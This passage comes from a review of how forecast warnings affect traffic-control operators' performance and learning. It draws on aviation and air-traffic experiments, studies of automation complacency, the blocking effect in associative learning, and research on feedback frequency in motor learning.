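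Twelve people took part, six of them private pilots. Each person used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a fuel system, a power plant and a heat exchanger for a single failure, and followed a checklist to correct the failure once they found it. Failures took between 39 and 199 seconds to reach the alarm range. Some runs had no countdown, some showed one at the end of an alert message, and others showed one beside the reading.

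With a countdown, participants noticed failures after 33 seconds on average, compared with 64 seconds without one. They also started the checklist about 30 seconds earlier. Those 30 seconds may not matter much when a failure takes three minutes to reach the alarm range, but they could let the person act before the alarm when it takes only 39 seconds.

The countdown's position made little difference to how soon participants noticed a failure, but it seemed to matter more for memory and diagnosis. Participants remembered the initial time to the alarm best when the countdown was beside the reading. They diagnosed failures slightly better when it was in the alert message, though the results for diagnosis varied with how the rest of the display was drawn.

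Non-pilots detected failures better with the alert message, while pilots did better with the countdown beside the reading or with no countdown. Trujillo and colleagues think the pilots were used to scanning instruments and were already looking at the dials. The non-pilots could wait for a message and then follow the checklist it led to. Trujillo and colleagues point out that they didn't have to understand the system to correct the fault.

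Participants said that the countdown reduced their workload, and they rated the work of determining the system's state about 43% lower with it. Every countdown in the experiment was correct, so the results show what people can gain from a perfect forecast but not how they treat one that is sometimes wrong.

### Advice that is sometimes poor

In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) studied less dependable software for the Federal Aviation Administration. Their 16 participants worked at the agency's technical centre but had no experience with traffic flow management tools or procedures. In each scenario, a storm had closed the planned route of five flights, and the participant had four minutes to choose a new route for each flight from six alternatives.

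Each route had a score that rose with milder weather, lighter traffic and less delay. One fewer aircraft in the participant's own airspace added 14 points, one fewer in the neighbouring airspace added 9, and one minute less delay added 7.4. Avoiding one aircraft in the participant's own airspace therefore offset almost two minutes of delay.

The participant had to select a route and wait three seconds to see its conditions. Checking all six routes for all five flights would have meant waiting for at least 90 of the 240 seconds. In eight of the ten scenarios, software recommended either one route or three for each flight and showed their details immediately.

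Woroch and colleagues varied how good the recommendations were. In the reliable scenarios with one recommendation, the software recommended the best route for four of the five flights and the second-best for the other. In the unreliable ones, it always recommended the second- or third-best. Even the "unreliable" tool was therefore fairly good, and never recommended anything as bad as diverting traffic onto a blocked road.

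The experiment also varied how busy participants were. During the rerouting, they had to answer messages and watch a grid of airspace sectors, with either 4 or 10 items in each task. The grid imitated the congestion alerts that real traffic managers receive. When a cell turned red, the participant typed the sector, the time and the predicted number of aircraft into a form. Participants therefore received something like a forecast warning, but they only had to copy it out.

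Scores were higher with reliable recommendations and lower when participants were busy. Poor recommendations lowered scores less when participants had time to look at other routes, and scores were lowest when busy participants had unreliable recommendations. This is a problem for congestion warnings because operators are likely to be busiest when the network is close to jamming.

The differences between conditions were fairly small. The published charts of average scores run only from 3,950 to 4,300 points, so no condition scored even 10% higher than another. Woroch and colleagues analysed the two scenarios without recommendations separately, so the experiment shows that a better tool produced better choices, but not whether a mediocre tool was better than none.

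Half the participants had also learned when they could trust the tool, whose reliability depended on the direction of the flights and on which of two algorithms was in use. The training made no difference when participants had few other tasks, but the trained group clearly outscored the untrained group when they were busy. The training probably saved them from checking routes in scenarios where the recommendation was good.

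Participants' own ratings support this explanation. After each flight, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had relied on the recommendation. The average was 6.5 in reliable scenarios and 4.1 in unreliable ones, and most of that difference came from the trained group. The untrained participants said they relied on the recommendation about equally in both.

Woroch and colleagues also report that people relied on the tool more when busy, but the averages they give, 5.14 and 5.16, are almost the same. At the end of the experiment, the same people said they were much more likely to use a recommendation when busy. Their answers may reflect how they thought they had behaved.

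When the tool was reliable, participants did better with one recommendation than with three. Woroch and colleagues say that three worked better when the tool was unreliable, and they advise designers to offer several options in that case. The difference with the unreliable tool could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), so this experiment gives little support for the advice.

### Showing the operator how uncertain a forecast is

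An operator needs a probability to apply the cost–loss rule, but experiments at Delft University of Technology suggest that people may find probabilities hard to use.

Tielrooij (2022), in *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty*, studied how landings are planned at a busy airport. A single runway typically handles 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, so each landing slot lasts a little over a minute. Predictions of when an airborne aircraft will reach its arrival point, made 20 minutes ahead, typically have a standard deviation of about 30 seconds. For an aircraft still on the ground, the standard deviation can be 15 minutes. A planner who fixes the order of landings early may therefore have to change it later, which wastes the fuel that early planning was meant to save.

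Tielrooij designed a display to help with this. It was a time line, with aircraft moving from right to left as they approached the runway, and above it a graph of expected demand for the runway. Each aircraft needs the runway to itself for a fixed interval, s. The chance that an aircraft is using the runway at time t is therefore the chance that it arrived within the last s seconds. Adding this up for all the aircraft gives the expected demand:

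expected demand at t = sum over all aircraft of the probability of arrival between t − s and t

The runway can serve one aircraft at a time, so a value above 1 suggests that too many will arrive together. The graph therefore works as a continuous congestion forecast.

Suppose two aircraft will certainly need the runway at the same moment. The graph shows a demand of 2, which is twice the capacity. Now suppose the arrival times are uncertain, and each aircraft has a 50% chance of needing the runway at that moment. Expected demand is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is within capacity. Yet if the two chances are independent, there is a 25% chance that both aircraft will need the runway at once. Accounting for uncertainty makes the display more accurate about each aircraft, but it also makes a conflict between them harder to see.

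Several participants in the first experiment complained of roughly this. All 16 participants were staff, students or former students of aerospace engineering, and they planned landings at least 200 seconds apart on a two-hour time line. The simulation ran at 30 times normal speed, so each aircraft was on the screen for about four minutes. In half the runs, the display showed the uncertainty in the arrival times, and in the other half it showed each prediction as exact. Some runs also had a delay bar, which showed how long the runway would need to clear the excess demand.

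Without the delay bar, participants who saw the uncertainty moved aircraft around less, which saves fuel, but left more aircraft too close together. With the bar, neither difference was statistically reliable. Participants found the display with uncertainty more demanding whether or not it had the bar. They also showed no real preference between moving certain and uncertain flights, which suggests that few used the extra information.

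When traffic was heavy, four participants ignored most of the display and spaced the aircraft symbols evenly. Only three seemed to understand how the delay bar related to the excess demand on the graph.

Tielrooij tried to fix these problems in a second experiment with eight of the same people. It had less traffic, better instructions, and software that made small corrections during the last simulated hour. It also made some flights much less certain than others, so that the difference would be easier to see. But showing the uncertainty had no reliable effect on how many changes people made or on how often aircraft ended up too close together. In the easier scenario, people who saw it made larger changes than necessary. A third experiment, with two runways, showed no advantage either.

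The experiments had so few participants that they could have missed a modest benefit. They also compared two versions of a forecast, so they can't show whether a forecast is better than none. A graph of expected demand is only one way to show uncertainty. A message such as "70% chance of spillback in ten minutes" would be much simpler but would give the operator less information.

Tielrooij attributes the results more to the task than to the graph. To plan with exact predictions, an operator needs a mental model of how the system will develop. With uncertain predictions, the operator has to know how it could develop and how likely each possibility is, which is difficult with four minutes per aircraft.

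Real forecasts might also be too imprecise for such a display. When Tielrooij applied the display to prediction errors recorded in 2014, it offered little useful information more than 30 minutes ahead. He proposes instead showing the operator only the time up to which flights are unlikely to change places in the queue. A road operator might benefit from something similar, such as a mark showing how far ahead the current forecast is good enough to act on.

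### What false alarms do to the response

Operators learn how dependable a warning is partly from being told and partly from experience, and they can draw the wrong conclusion from either. Woroch and colleagues review several earlier experiments on this, none of them about road congestion.

Woroch and colleagues report that Dixon and Wickens (2006) found imperfect alerts useful to busy people if the alerts are at least 70 to 75% accurate. A control room would need to be careful with this figure, because a system can be accurate overall even when most of its warnings are wrong. Only 32% of the invented system's warnings were right, but it was 90% accurate overall because it was correctly silent in most periods.

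Knowing how accurate an aid is doesn't always improve people's performance. In a laboratory study by Wiegmann (2002), some participants who learned that an aid was, say, 80% reliable agreed with it about 80% of the time. On yes-or-no judgements, always agreeing with such an aid would make a person right 80% of the time. Agreeing only 80% of the time, and choosing at random when to disagree, would lower that to 68%, made up of 64% from agreeing when the aid is correct (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% from disagreeing when it is wrong (0.2 × 0.2).

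An operator can beat 80%, but only by disagreeing with the warning mostly when it is wrong. That takes knowledge the software lacks, such as the fact that the school near the junction is closed today. An operator who understands the network well can therefore get more out of an imperfect warning than one who has only the warning.

Warnings may work better when they express likelihood in words rather than percentages. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that people made better use of alerts that gave a rough likelihood, such as "possible" or "likely". Woroch and colleagues took this result and Wiegmann's as reasons to describe their own tool's reliability in words. Such graded warnings would be easy to add to a congestion forecast and take less effort to use than the Delft graph did.

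An aid can also be useful even if it makes quite a few mistakes. In an experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues (2015), software suggested how to keep aircraft apart. Even the unreliable version solved the conflict without creating a new one 80% of the time, and people did better with either version than with no automation. Woroch and colleagues' own analysis lacks this comparison with an unaided group. However, the unreliable version failed only one time in five, which is very different from a warning that is false two times in three.

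One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance, because the operator tires of acting for nothing, and misses to weaken reliance, because the operator no longer trusts that no warning means no congestion. The experiments from NASA, the FAA and Delft can't test this. NASA's countdowns were never wrong. The FAA's tool always recommended something, so its errors were neither false alarms nor misses. Participants in the FAA experiment could look up other routes themselves. The number of routes they checked would have been a good measure of their attention to the underlying information, but the published results give scores, response times and ratings, not that number.

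The missing alerts in Coventry were a kind of missed warning, and participants responded by intervening more. This suggests that people won't always take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well, at least when they can see for themselves that something has stopped.

### Lead time, workload and the form of the aid

The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can rank the aids by their results. The table sets out the main differences.

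| Aid | Participants | Notice before the problem | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber border on a stopped driverless car | 24 | None | Fewer calls for help, both needed and unneeded |
| Countdown to a cockpit alarm | 12 | Up to 199 seconds | Failures noticed about 30 seconds sooner |
| Recommended routes around a storm | 16 | None, since the route had already closed | Better choices when the recommendations were better |
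| Uncertainty shown in landing forecasts | 16, then 8 | Up to 2 simulated hours (4 real minutes) | No consistent improvement |

The shortest forecast, NASA's countdown, produced the largest gain, but its short horizon may not be the reason. The countdown was also always correct, concerned one failure at a time and came with a checklist. An operator warned that a junction will fill has to find a response, and may have several junctions to think about.

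The pattern for workload is clearer. Participants said that the countdown, which saved them a calculation, made their work easier, and that the Delft display, which gave them another quantity to interpret, made it harder. In the FAA experiment, being busy made participants more vulnerable to poor advice. These results favour a simple warning for a busy operator, provided that it is reliable. They give less reason to simplify the display for quiet periods, when the operator has time to study the network.

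Which form of aid works best is harder to judge. NASA's comparison is the most useful because it presented the same countdown either in an alert message or next to the relevant reading. The two worked about equally well overall, with hints that novices gain more from the message and experienced people from the countdown next to the reading. The experiment did not compare an alarm with a full predicted trajectory, such as a curve of the queue's expected length over the next ten minutes. The Delft display showed a trajectory, but it was never tested against a plain alarm.

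No study appears to have compared how operators of automated traffic handle the same jams with a forecast warning, with a detection alert and with no aid, which would be the most direct way to measure what the forecast adds. Nor does anyone seem to have varied a congestion warning's lead time while keeping its accuracy constant. Because the two usually change together, a control room whose operators ignore early warnings can't tell whether the warnings come too soon or are too often wrong.

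Another gap is that the participants in these four experiments, except for NASA's six private pilots, were mostly novices at the work or had no professional experience of it. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to behave differently, since they have solutions that have worked before and may reject a conflicting recommendation even when it is better.

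## How a warning can take the place of the operator's own model

Operators with a good warning system may learn less about their network than operators without one, even while they prevent more jams. There are at least four possible explanations from psychology. Operators may look at the network less, stop making predictions, associate jams with the warning rather than with what causes them, or prevent jams so well that nobody can tell which warnings were correct.

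These explanations come from factories, cockpits and laboratories, so it is a hypothesis that any of them applies to traffic operators. There is also a good case that people can learn from warnings and that depending on a good tool is often sensible.

### Less reason to look

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of complacency, which roughly means checking an automated system too little. It concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator is in this position when talking to the police on the phone about a crash while software monitors the other junctions.

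It can be reasonable for an operator to check junctions less often when a warning system is running. The invented system warned of 90% of congested periods and 10% of clear ones, with congestion in 5% of periods. Without the system, one check in 20 would find a junction about to jam. With the system running and giving no warning, only about one in 172 would. Each check takes as long as before but is about one-ninth as likely to find anything, so an operator with other work would make fewer of them.

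However, operators also learn from these checks. Someone who looks at the junction after a road closure sees how quickly cars arrive, which lane fills first and how often nothing happens. An operator who looks only after a warning sees an unrepresentative sample. If the software warns whenever a detector counts more than 25 vehicles a minute, the count will be high every time the operator looks, so they can't compare it with the count on a quiet morning.

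Operators' attention also lapses without warnings. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A warning can therefore reduce only the attention that operators would have given without it.

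If this explanation is right, operators with a reliable warning should look less often at cameras and sensor readings before a jam, and those who look least should know the fewest early signs. Two results would count against the explanation: eye-tracking could show that operators look just as often as they did before they had the warning, or operators who look less could recognise the early signs equally well. Looking may also not be enough to learn these signs, since Bainbridge points out that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are.

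### Fewer predictions to correct

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where machines had taken over routine control and people had to step in when something went wrong. To deal with an unusual fault, an operator must work out a new strategy from knowledge of how the plant behaves. People develop that knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and frequent use makes it easier to recall. Automation takes away this practice but still leaves the operator to handle the situations that need the most skill.

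A traffic operator without warnings practises predicting congestion whenever a road closes. If the operator expects a junction to fill in 15 minutes and it takes 30, they can learn from the error. An operator who waits for the warning makes no prediction to correct. They still have to choose a response, so they may become very good at diverting traffic while remaining poor at foreseeing where it will build up. Software that also recommended the diversion would take away their practice at choosing a response too.

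The operator may also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A traffic operator who turns to a junction only when a warning sounds has to work out what is happening there in the minute or two available for a decision.

The effect may not appear until new operators replace the current ones. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly warn that people who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for a task from the start may never develop the skills to judge the agents' work. Both arguments rest on theory and earlier research,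 and neither source measures how quickly a traffic operator's knowledge would fade.

Experiments on learning movements offer a more direct test. In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite explain in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that, under this hypothesis, feedback helps people learn when they use it to reduce errors but harms learning when they rely on it. Someone who is told the size of every error may never learn to detect errors unaided.

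The early evidence had a serious flaw. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, describe two experiments in which people who received feedback on 10% of attempts later did better without feedback than people who received it on every attempt. Every group received feedback ten times, so the 10% group made ten times as many attempts as the group that always received it.

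Schmidt and Shapiro corrected this in an experiment with 48 students, who had to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group heard its time after each of 102 attempts, and another after every third attempt. When tested two days later without feedback, the second group made slightly smaller errors, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Schmidt and Shapiro thought their experiments as a whole supported the hypothesis, partly because people who had received feedback only as a summary after a set of attempts did better once it stopped.

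More recent results are mixed. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people learning to balance improved with feedback on 67% of attempts but not with feedback on every attempt. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* reports the opposite for an arm movement learned with sound feedback. After the sound was removed, people who had heard it on every attempt remembered the movement better than those who had heard it on half.

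*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* combines 37 studies with 1,145 participants. People who had received less feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations on tests immediately after practice, and by 0.21, a small advantage, on tests about a day later. The difference between the two results is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), so the studies don't confirm the common view that the benefit of less feedback emerges with time.

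A fall in performance when feedback stops doesn't necessarily mean that the feedback did harm. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning* describes a group that trained for ten weeks with a visual display of their voices. During training they did better than a control group that practised without the display, but once it was removed the two groups did about the same. The display gave no lasting benefit, but it apparently didn't reduce what they learned.

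The students heard their time after moving the slide, whereas an operator gets the forecast before the event, often before making any prediction. This difference could make dependence more likely in traffic control than in the movement experiments, but it also means that those experiments can't show how large the effect would be.

A study could test the practice explanation by having operators write down a prediction before each warning. If these operators learned no more than those who only waited for the warning, lack of practice at predicting would be a poor explanation.

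### How a warning can block learning about its causes

An operator could watch every jam closely and still learn little if the warnings had already made the jams unsurprising. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that describes this effect. They developed it for animals, and psychologists later applied it to people.

In the rule, each cue has a strength, which is 0 when the learner expects nothing from it and 1 when the learner fully expects the event. When cues appear together, their strengths add up. After each event, every cue that was present changes according to the error that remains:

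change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the cues present)

The outcome is 1 if the junction jams and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the cue is the closure of a nearby road. The operator doesn't expect the first jam at all, so the error is 1 and the cue's strength rises by 0.2. At the second jam the error is 0.8, so the strength rises by 0.16, to 0.36. After five jams the strength is 0.67.

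Now suppose the operator has already learned to trust a warning, which has a strength of 0.9, and has paid no attention to road closures. When the warning and the closure occur together, the error is only 0.1, so each gains 0.02. At the next jam their total strength is 0.94 and the error is 0.06, so each gains even less.

| Jams so far | Closure without a warning | Closure with the warning | Warning |
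|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Psychologists call this effect blocking. More experience would barely help this operator. As long as the warning precedes every jam, the closure's strength can't rise above 0.05, because at that point the two strengths add up to 1.

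A single jam that the system failed to warn about would have a larger effect. The operator would hardly expect the jam from the closure alone, so the error would be about 0.95 and the closure's strength would rise by 0.19, about four times as much as it rose over five jams with a warning. The operator would also learn more about the closure if the warning were unreliable. If the warning's strength were 0.32, to match the 32% of warnings that were correct in the invented system, the closure's strength would reach about 0.31 after five jams in a row.

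The order in which the operator learns the cues matters too. When a new operator learns the closure and the warning together, with both strengths starting at 0, the closure's strength reaches 0.46 after five jams. For a veteran who had already learned the closure to 0.67 before the warnings were introduced, its strength would rise a little further. The rule therefore predicts that a warning can prevent learning, but not that it would make a veteran forget. If a veteran's predictions got worse, the cause would probably be the lack of practice that Bainbridge describes.

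Leon Kamin discovered blocking in rats in the late 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light that he later presented with the noise. Dickinson, Shanks and Evenden (1984) found something similar in people playing a video game in which they fired shells at tanks crossing a minefield. Those who had first watched mines destroy tanks gave less credit to the shells. Brain recordings also give some support to the idea that people register errors in their expectations. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes a signal that appears about a quarter of a second after feedback that is worse than expected.

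But blocking is less dependable than its place in textbooks suggests. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 failures to find it in rodents, using methods very similar or identical to those of published experiments. In people, *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning* (James Schmidt and Jan De Houwer, 2019) reports no blocking in a colour-identification task when participants were not told to learn anything. Learning without instruction is probably closer to an operator's situation, since an operator's job is to keep traffic moving and any learning about road closures is incidental.

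It may also matter that the warning doesn't cause the jam. Waldmann and Holyoak (1992) found blocking when people thought of the cues as possible causes, but not when they thought of them as effects. An operator who knows that the closure causes the jam and the warning only reports it may well learn about the closure anyway. But Shanks and López (1996) found that the causal order made no difference, so psychologists still disagree.

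Varying the order of training would be a good test of blocking in traffic operators. One group could learn the network before receiving warnings and another could receive warnings first, with both groups seeing the same total number of jams. If both groups learned equally well which closures lead to jams, blocking would not be the explanation.

### When success hides the outcome

The blocking example assumes that the junction jams, but the operator's job is to prevent that. A prevented jam looks the same as a false alarm, both to the operator and in the control-room log. An operator who receives 20 warnings, diverts traffic every time and never sees a jam can't tell how many of the warnings were false alarms.

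If diversions always work, the 20 clear junctions give the operator no evidence about whether the warnings were correct. If diversions work only 90% of the time, the chance of seeing no jam would be about 12% (0.9^20) if all 20 warnings were correct, and 100% if all 20 were false alarms. The clear junctions would then be evidence that the warnings were false, and an operator who took them as proof of a good warning system would be wrong.

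An operator who always diverts traffic after a warning can't learn from experience whether the warnings are right often enough to justify the diversions. The operator also can't find out which closures would have caused a jam, how long the junction would have taken to fill, or where the queue would have gone.

Bainbridge noticed a related problem in industrial plants. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects, so that nobody sees a trend until it is beyond control. In traffic, the operator's own diversions would hide the trend in the same way.

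The problem also affects operators without warnings, because anyone who foresees a jam and prevents it will never see it. But operators without warnings usually act later, after they have seen the queue begin. Even operators who are warned often see part of the outcome. At the junction with the stalled lorry, 36 vehicles were already queueing when the diversion took effect. The operator could see that the warning was correct, but not whether the queue would have reached the next junction. With 20 minutes' notice, the queue might never form, so a longer lead time can help operators prevent jams but leave them with less to learn from.

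Researchers could check this by asking operators what share of their warnings were correct and comparing their answers with a simulation in which nobody intervened. If operators who always acted gave accurate answers, they must have been learning from something else, such as short queues that formed before the diversion took effect.

### How operators could learn from warnings

A warning can also show an operator where to look. Suppose an operator looks after ten junctions but can watch only one at a time. Out of 50 jams, they will happen to be watching the right junction for about 5. A system that warns of 90% of jams would let them watch 45 from an early stage. So although warnings make it reasonable to look less at quiet junctions, they could also give the operator nine times as many chances to see how a jam develops.

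Each warning also helps to label what the operator sees. A slight slowing on one approach would otherwise look like ordinary traffic, but the warning gives the operator a reason to compare it with earlier cases, and the operator may eventually recognise such slowing before the warning sounds. The arm-movement experiment shows that people can learn from a signal given on every attempt and keep what they learned after the signal stops.

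Bainbridge also gives some support to this view. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of practice controlling and thinking about the process in their normal work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. By this argument, an operator who investigates three congestion warnings a day could know the network better than one who sees a warning every few months.

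A warning may also give the operator more time to think. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots said they planned in more depth with an autopilot when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, perhaps because they didn't also have to fly it. But when the difficulty came from conditions outside the aircraft, they reported less planning, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. Congestion forecasting seems closer to the second situation, since the software takes over some of the thinking about traffic.

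To learn from a warning, the operator has to use it as a reason to investigate, which takes spare time and access to the relevant information. In the NASA experiment with the countdown, participants could correct a fault by following a checklist without understanding the system. Similarly, an operator could respond to many warnings by posting the same message on the same sign and never learn why the junction fills. Bainbridge wondered whether people would learn less from a display so easy to take in that they didn't have to think about it. If so, operators could learn least from the warnings that are easiest to act on.

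### When it makes sense to depend on the warning

Learning the network takes time, and the effort may not be worthwhile if the warnings are almost always available. In the invented training example, knowledge of the network prevented spillback in an extra 20% of closures when there were no warnings. Its yearly value during outages is:

closures per year × share without warnings × 0.2 × loss from each spillback

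Suppose there are 500 closures a year, the warning system is down for 1% of them, and each spillback causes 100 vehicle-hours of delay. The operator's knowledge would then matter in 5 closures and prevent 1 spillback, saving 100 vehicle-hours. A manager could reasonably decide that weeks of training would do more good elsewhere. If the system were down for 10% of closures, the same knowledge would save 1,000 vehicle-hours, and the manager might decide differently.

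Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight allows for some dependence on warnings. They argue that overseers need enough knowledge to reduce a system's risks, not perfect knowledge. But enough knowledge includes knowing which action would help, so an operator who gets a congestion warning still has to know whether the alternative road can take the diverted traffic.

The calculation also leaves out the value of the operator's own knowledge when the system is working. That knowledge can help the operator recognise false alarms or act before a warning arrives. Outages may also be spread unevenly over the year. A power cut could disable the sensors and the traffic signals together, so the operator might lose the warnings on the day when a spillback would do the most damage.

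Relying on the warnings can be reasonable for one operator but risky for a whole control room. If every shift has a veteran who knows the network, a new colleague can safely rely on the warnings instead of spending time learning it. But once the veterans retire, there may be nobody left who can manage an outage.

### Which outcome to expect

The most reliable warnings probably pose the greatest risk to learning, because they give operators the least reason to check a quiet junction or make their own predictions, and the fewest surprises to learn from. Less reliable warnings give operators more to learn from, but also lead to unnecessary diversions and missed jams. This is not a reason to make a forecast worse, since operators can get the same practice in a simulator without delaying any traffic.

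The effect should also depend on experience. Newcomers who have always had dependable warnings are the most likely to learn little, because they have no earlier knowledge of the network and may never have needed to predict congestion themselves. Veterans already have a working model of the network, so they are more likely to notice when a warning conflicts with it and to learn from the difference, although they could still lose skill over the years through lack of practice.

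Depending on workload, the same warning could improve or weaken an operator's understanding of a junction. An operator who has ten quiet minutes after each warning can watch the queue develop, compare it with earlier ones and see how the diversion changes it. An operator with four other incidents to handle will probably divert the traffic and move on. Both may prevent the jam, but only the first is likely to know more about the junction afterwards.

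The operator also has to see some outcomes. If every diversion works before a queue appears, even an attentive operator with plenty of time will find it hard to learn which closures lead to jams. The operator probably learns best when a queue begins to form before the diversion takes effect, or when some warnings are so minor that the operator can safely wait and see.

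## Experiments in which the warning fails or is removed

In the invented training example, operators with warnings prevented 17 of 20 spillbacks whether or not they had learned anything about the network. To find out what an operator has learned, a researcher has to remove the warning, and the meaning of a poor result depends on how the researcher removes it.

### Misses, withdrawals and new situations

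Suppose operators have worked for a month with warnings about a junction that fills whenever a particular road closes. A researcher could close the road in a simulator and withhold the warning without telling anyone. Operators who still check the cameras will notice the queue, but those who assume that no warning means no congestion may miss it. This test of a single missed warning mainly measures attention, since someone who knows the junction perfectly can fail it by looking elsewhere.

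In an announced withdrawal, the researcher tells the operators that the warnings are off, so they know they have to look for congestion themselves. A poor result is therefore more likely to come from a lack of skill or knowledge. A pupil who does homework with an AI tool and then sits an exam without it is in a similar position.

A transfer test turns the warnings off and also changes the situation. For example, operators might face a road closure they haven't practised, so habit alone isn't enough to pass.

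Each possible explanation for a poor result calls for its own comparison:

| Explanation | Meaning | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost attention | The operator could do the task but wasn't looking | The same operator, told that the warnings are off |
| Lost skill | The operator could do the task before the warnings arrived, but no longer can | The operator's own score before the warnings |
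| Failure to learn | The operator never learned the task, but would have done so without the warnings | Operators who practised for as long without warnings |

Recovery time is also informative. An operator who returns to normal after ten closures probably lost little, while one who takes as long as a newcomer may have had little to recover.

Misses are hard to study because only the first one fully surprises a participant. Suppose 90% of unaided operators would notice a queue, but only 60% of those who expect a warning would. With one miss per person, a researcher would need about 32 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. Several misses per person give more data but teach people that the aid is unreliable.

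### When an aid misses something

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from air traffic control, where aids predict that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested such an aid with experienced controllers in two simulator experiments. The experiments simulated a future in which pilots would have more freedom to choose their own course, height and speed, so the controller's job would be rather like supervising vehicles that choose their own routes.

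Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with the aid when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The most likely explanation is that they were less attentive when using the aid, since fully qualified controllers are very unlikely to forget how to detect conflicts during an experiment, and the manual condition showed that controllers could find this one. However, a result about one conflict is limited evidence of what would happen with others.

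A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the software does. The scale runs from software that gathers and analyses information to software that chooses an action and carries it out.

Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 would mean that scores always rose with more automation, and −1 that they always fell.

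| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help performance in normal operation and hurt it after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size. Few of the experiments reported ordinary effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, which meant a large difference could count the same as a small one.

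The harm seemed greatest when software went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured that performance.

A forecast warning analyses information and leaves the choice of action to the operator, so it is on the safer side of the boundary. If the pattern holds, an operator should cope better with a missing warning than with a failure of software that normally diverts traffic by itself.

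The boundary may not be so clear, however. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which describes one of the 18 experiments, reports that recovery was worse when software carried out the task, but that people had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation when software chose between options. The experiment contributed almost nothing to the average for performance after a failure (tau = 0.025).

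Metzger and Parasuraman, whose work is also among the 18, found that an imperfect aid made one conflict harder to detect. Their work still has a tau of zero on every measure in the meta-analysis, whose method of combining several results into one ranking can hide a single important miss.

Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. A road network with thousands of drivers is arguably complex in this sense, so a result from a small laboratory task may not carry over to it.

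### Twelve seconds slower

A larger experiment found a clear difference that was hard to explain. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students at the University of Western Australia. Each student supervised a simulated sector that usually held about eight aircraft. Students had to predict when two would pass too close together and send one of them 1,000 feet higher.

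All the students first learned to do this by hand. Half of them then got software that highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same height, whether or not the two would conflict. The other half got software that resolved conflicts by itself. Each program handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly over three half-hour scenarios and did nothing about the other six.

Students whose software normally resolved the conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to deal with the ones it missed (d = 0.46). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14).

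Lost attention may explain the delay. The slower group trusted its software much more (d = 0.95) and tended to feel less engaged, though the difference in engagement was borderline (p = 0.05). Some of the delay may also reflect a lack of recent practice, since the slower group had only the six misses to resolve, while students with the highlighting software had to resolve conflicts themselves throughout, up to 30 in all.

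The students with highlighting also made more false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely (d = 0.63), so part of their speed may have been a general readiness to act. None of this is long-term loss of skill, since training and testing took place in one session.

Griffiths and colleagues had each student rate their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. They found that when a student's rating rose one point above that student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. For a traffic operator, the risk would be a miss during a busy peak.

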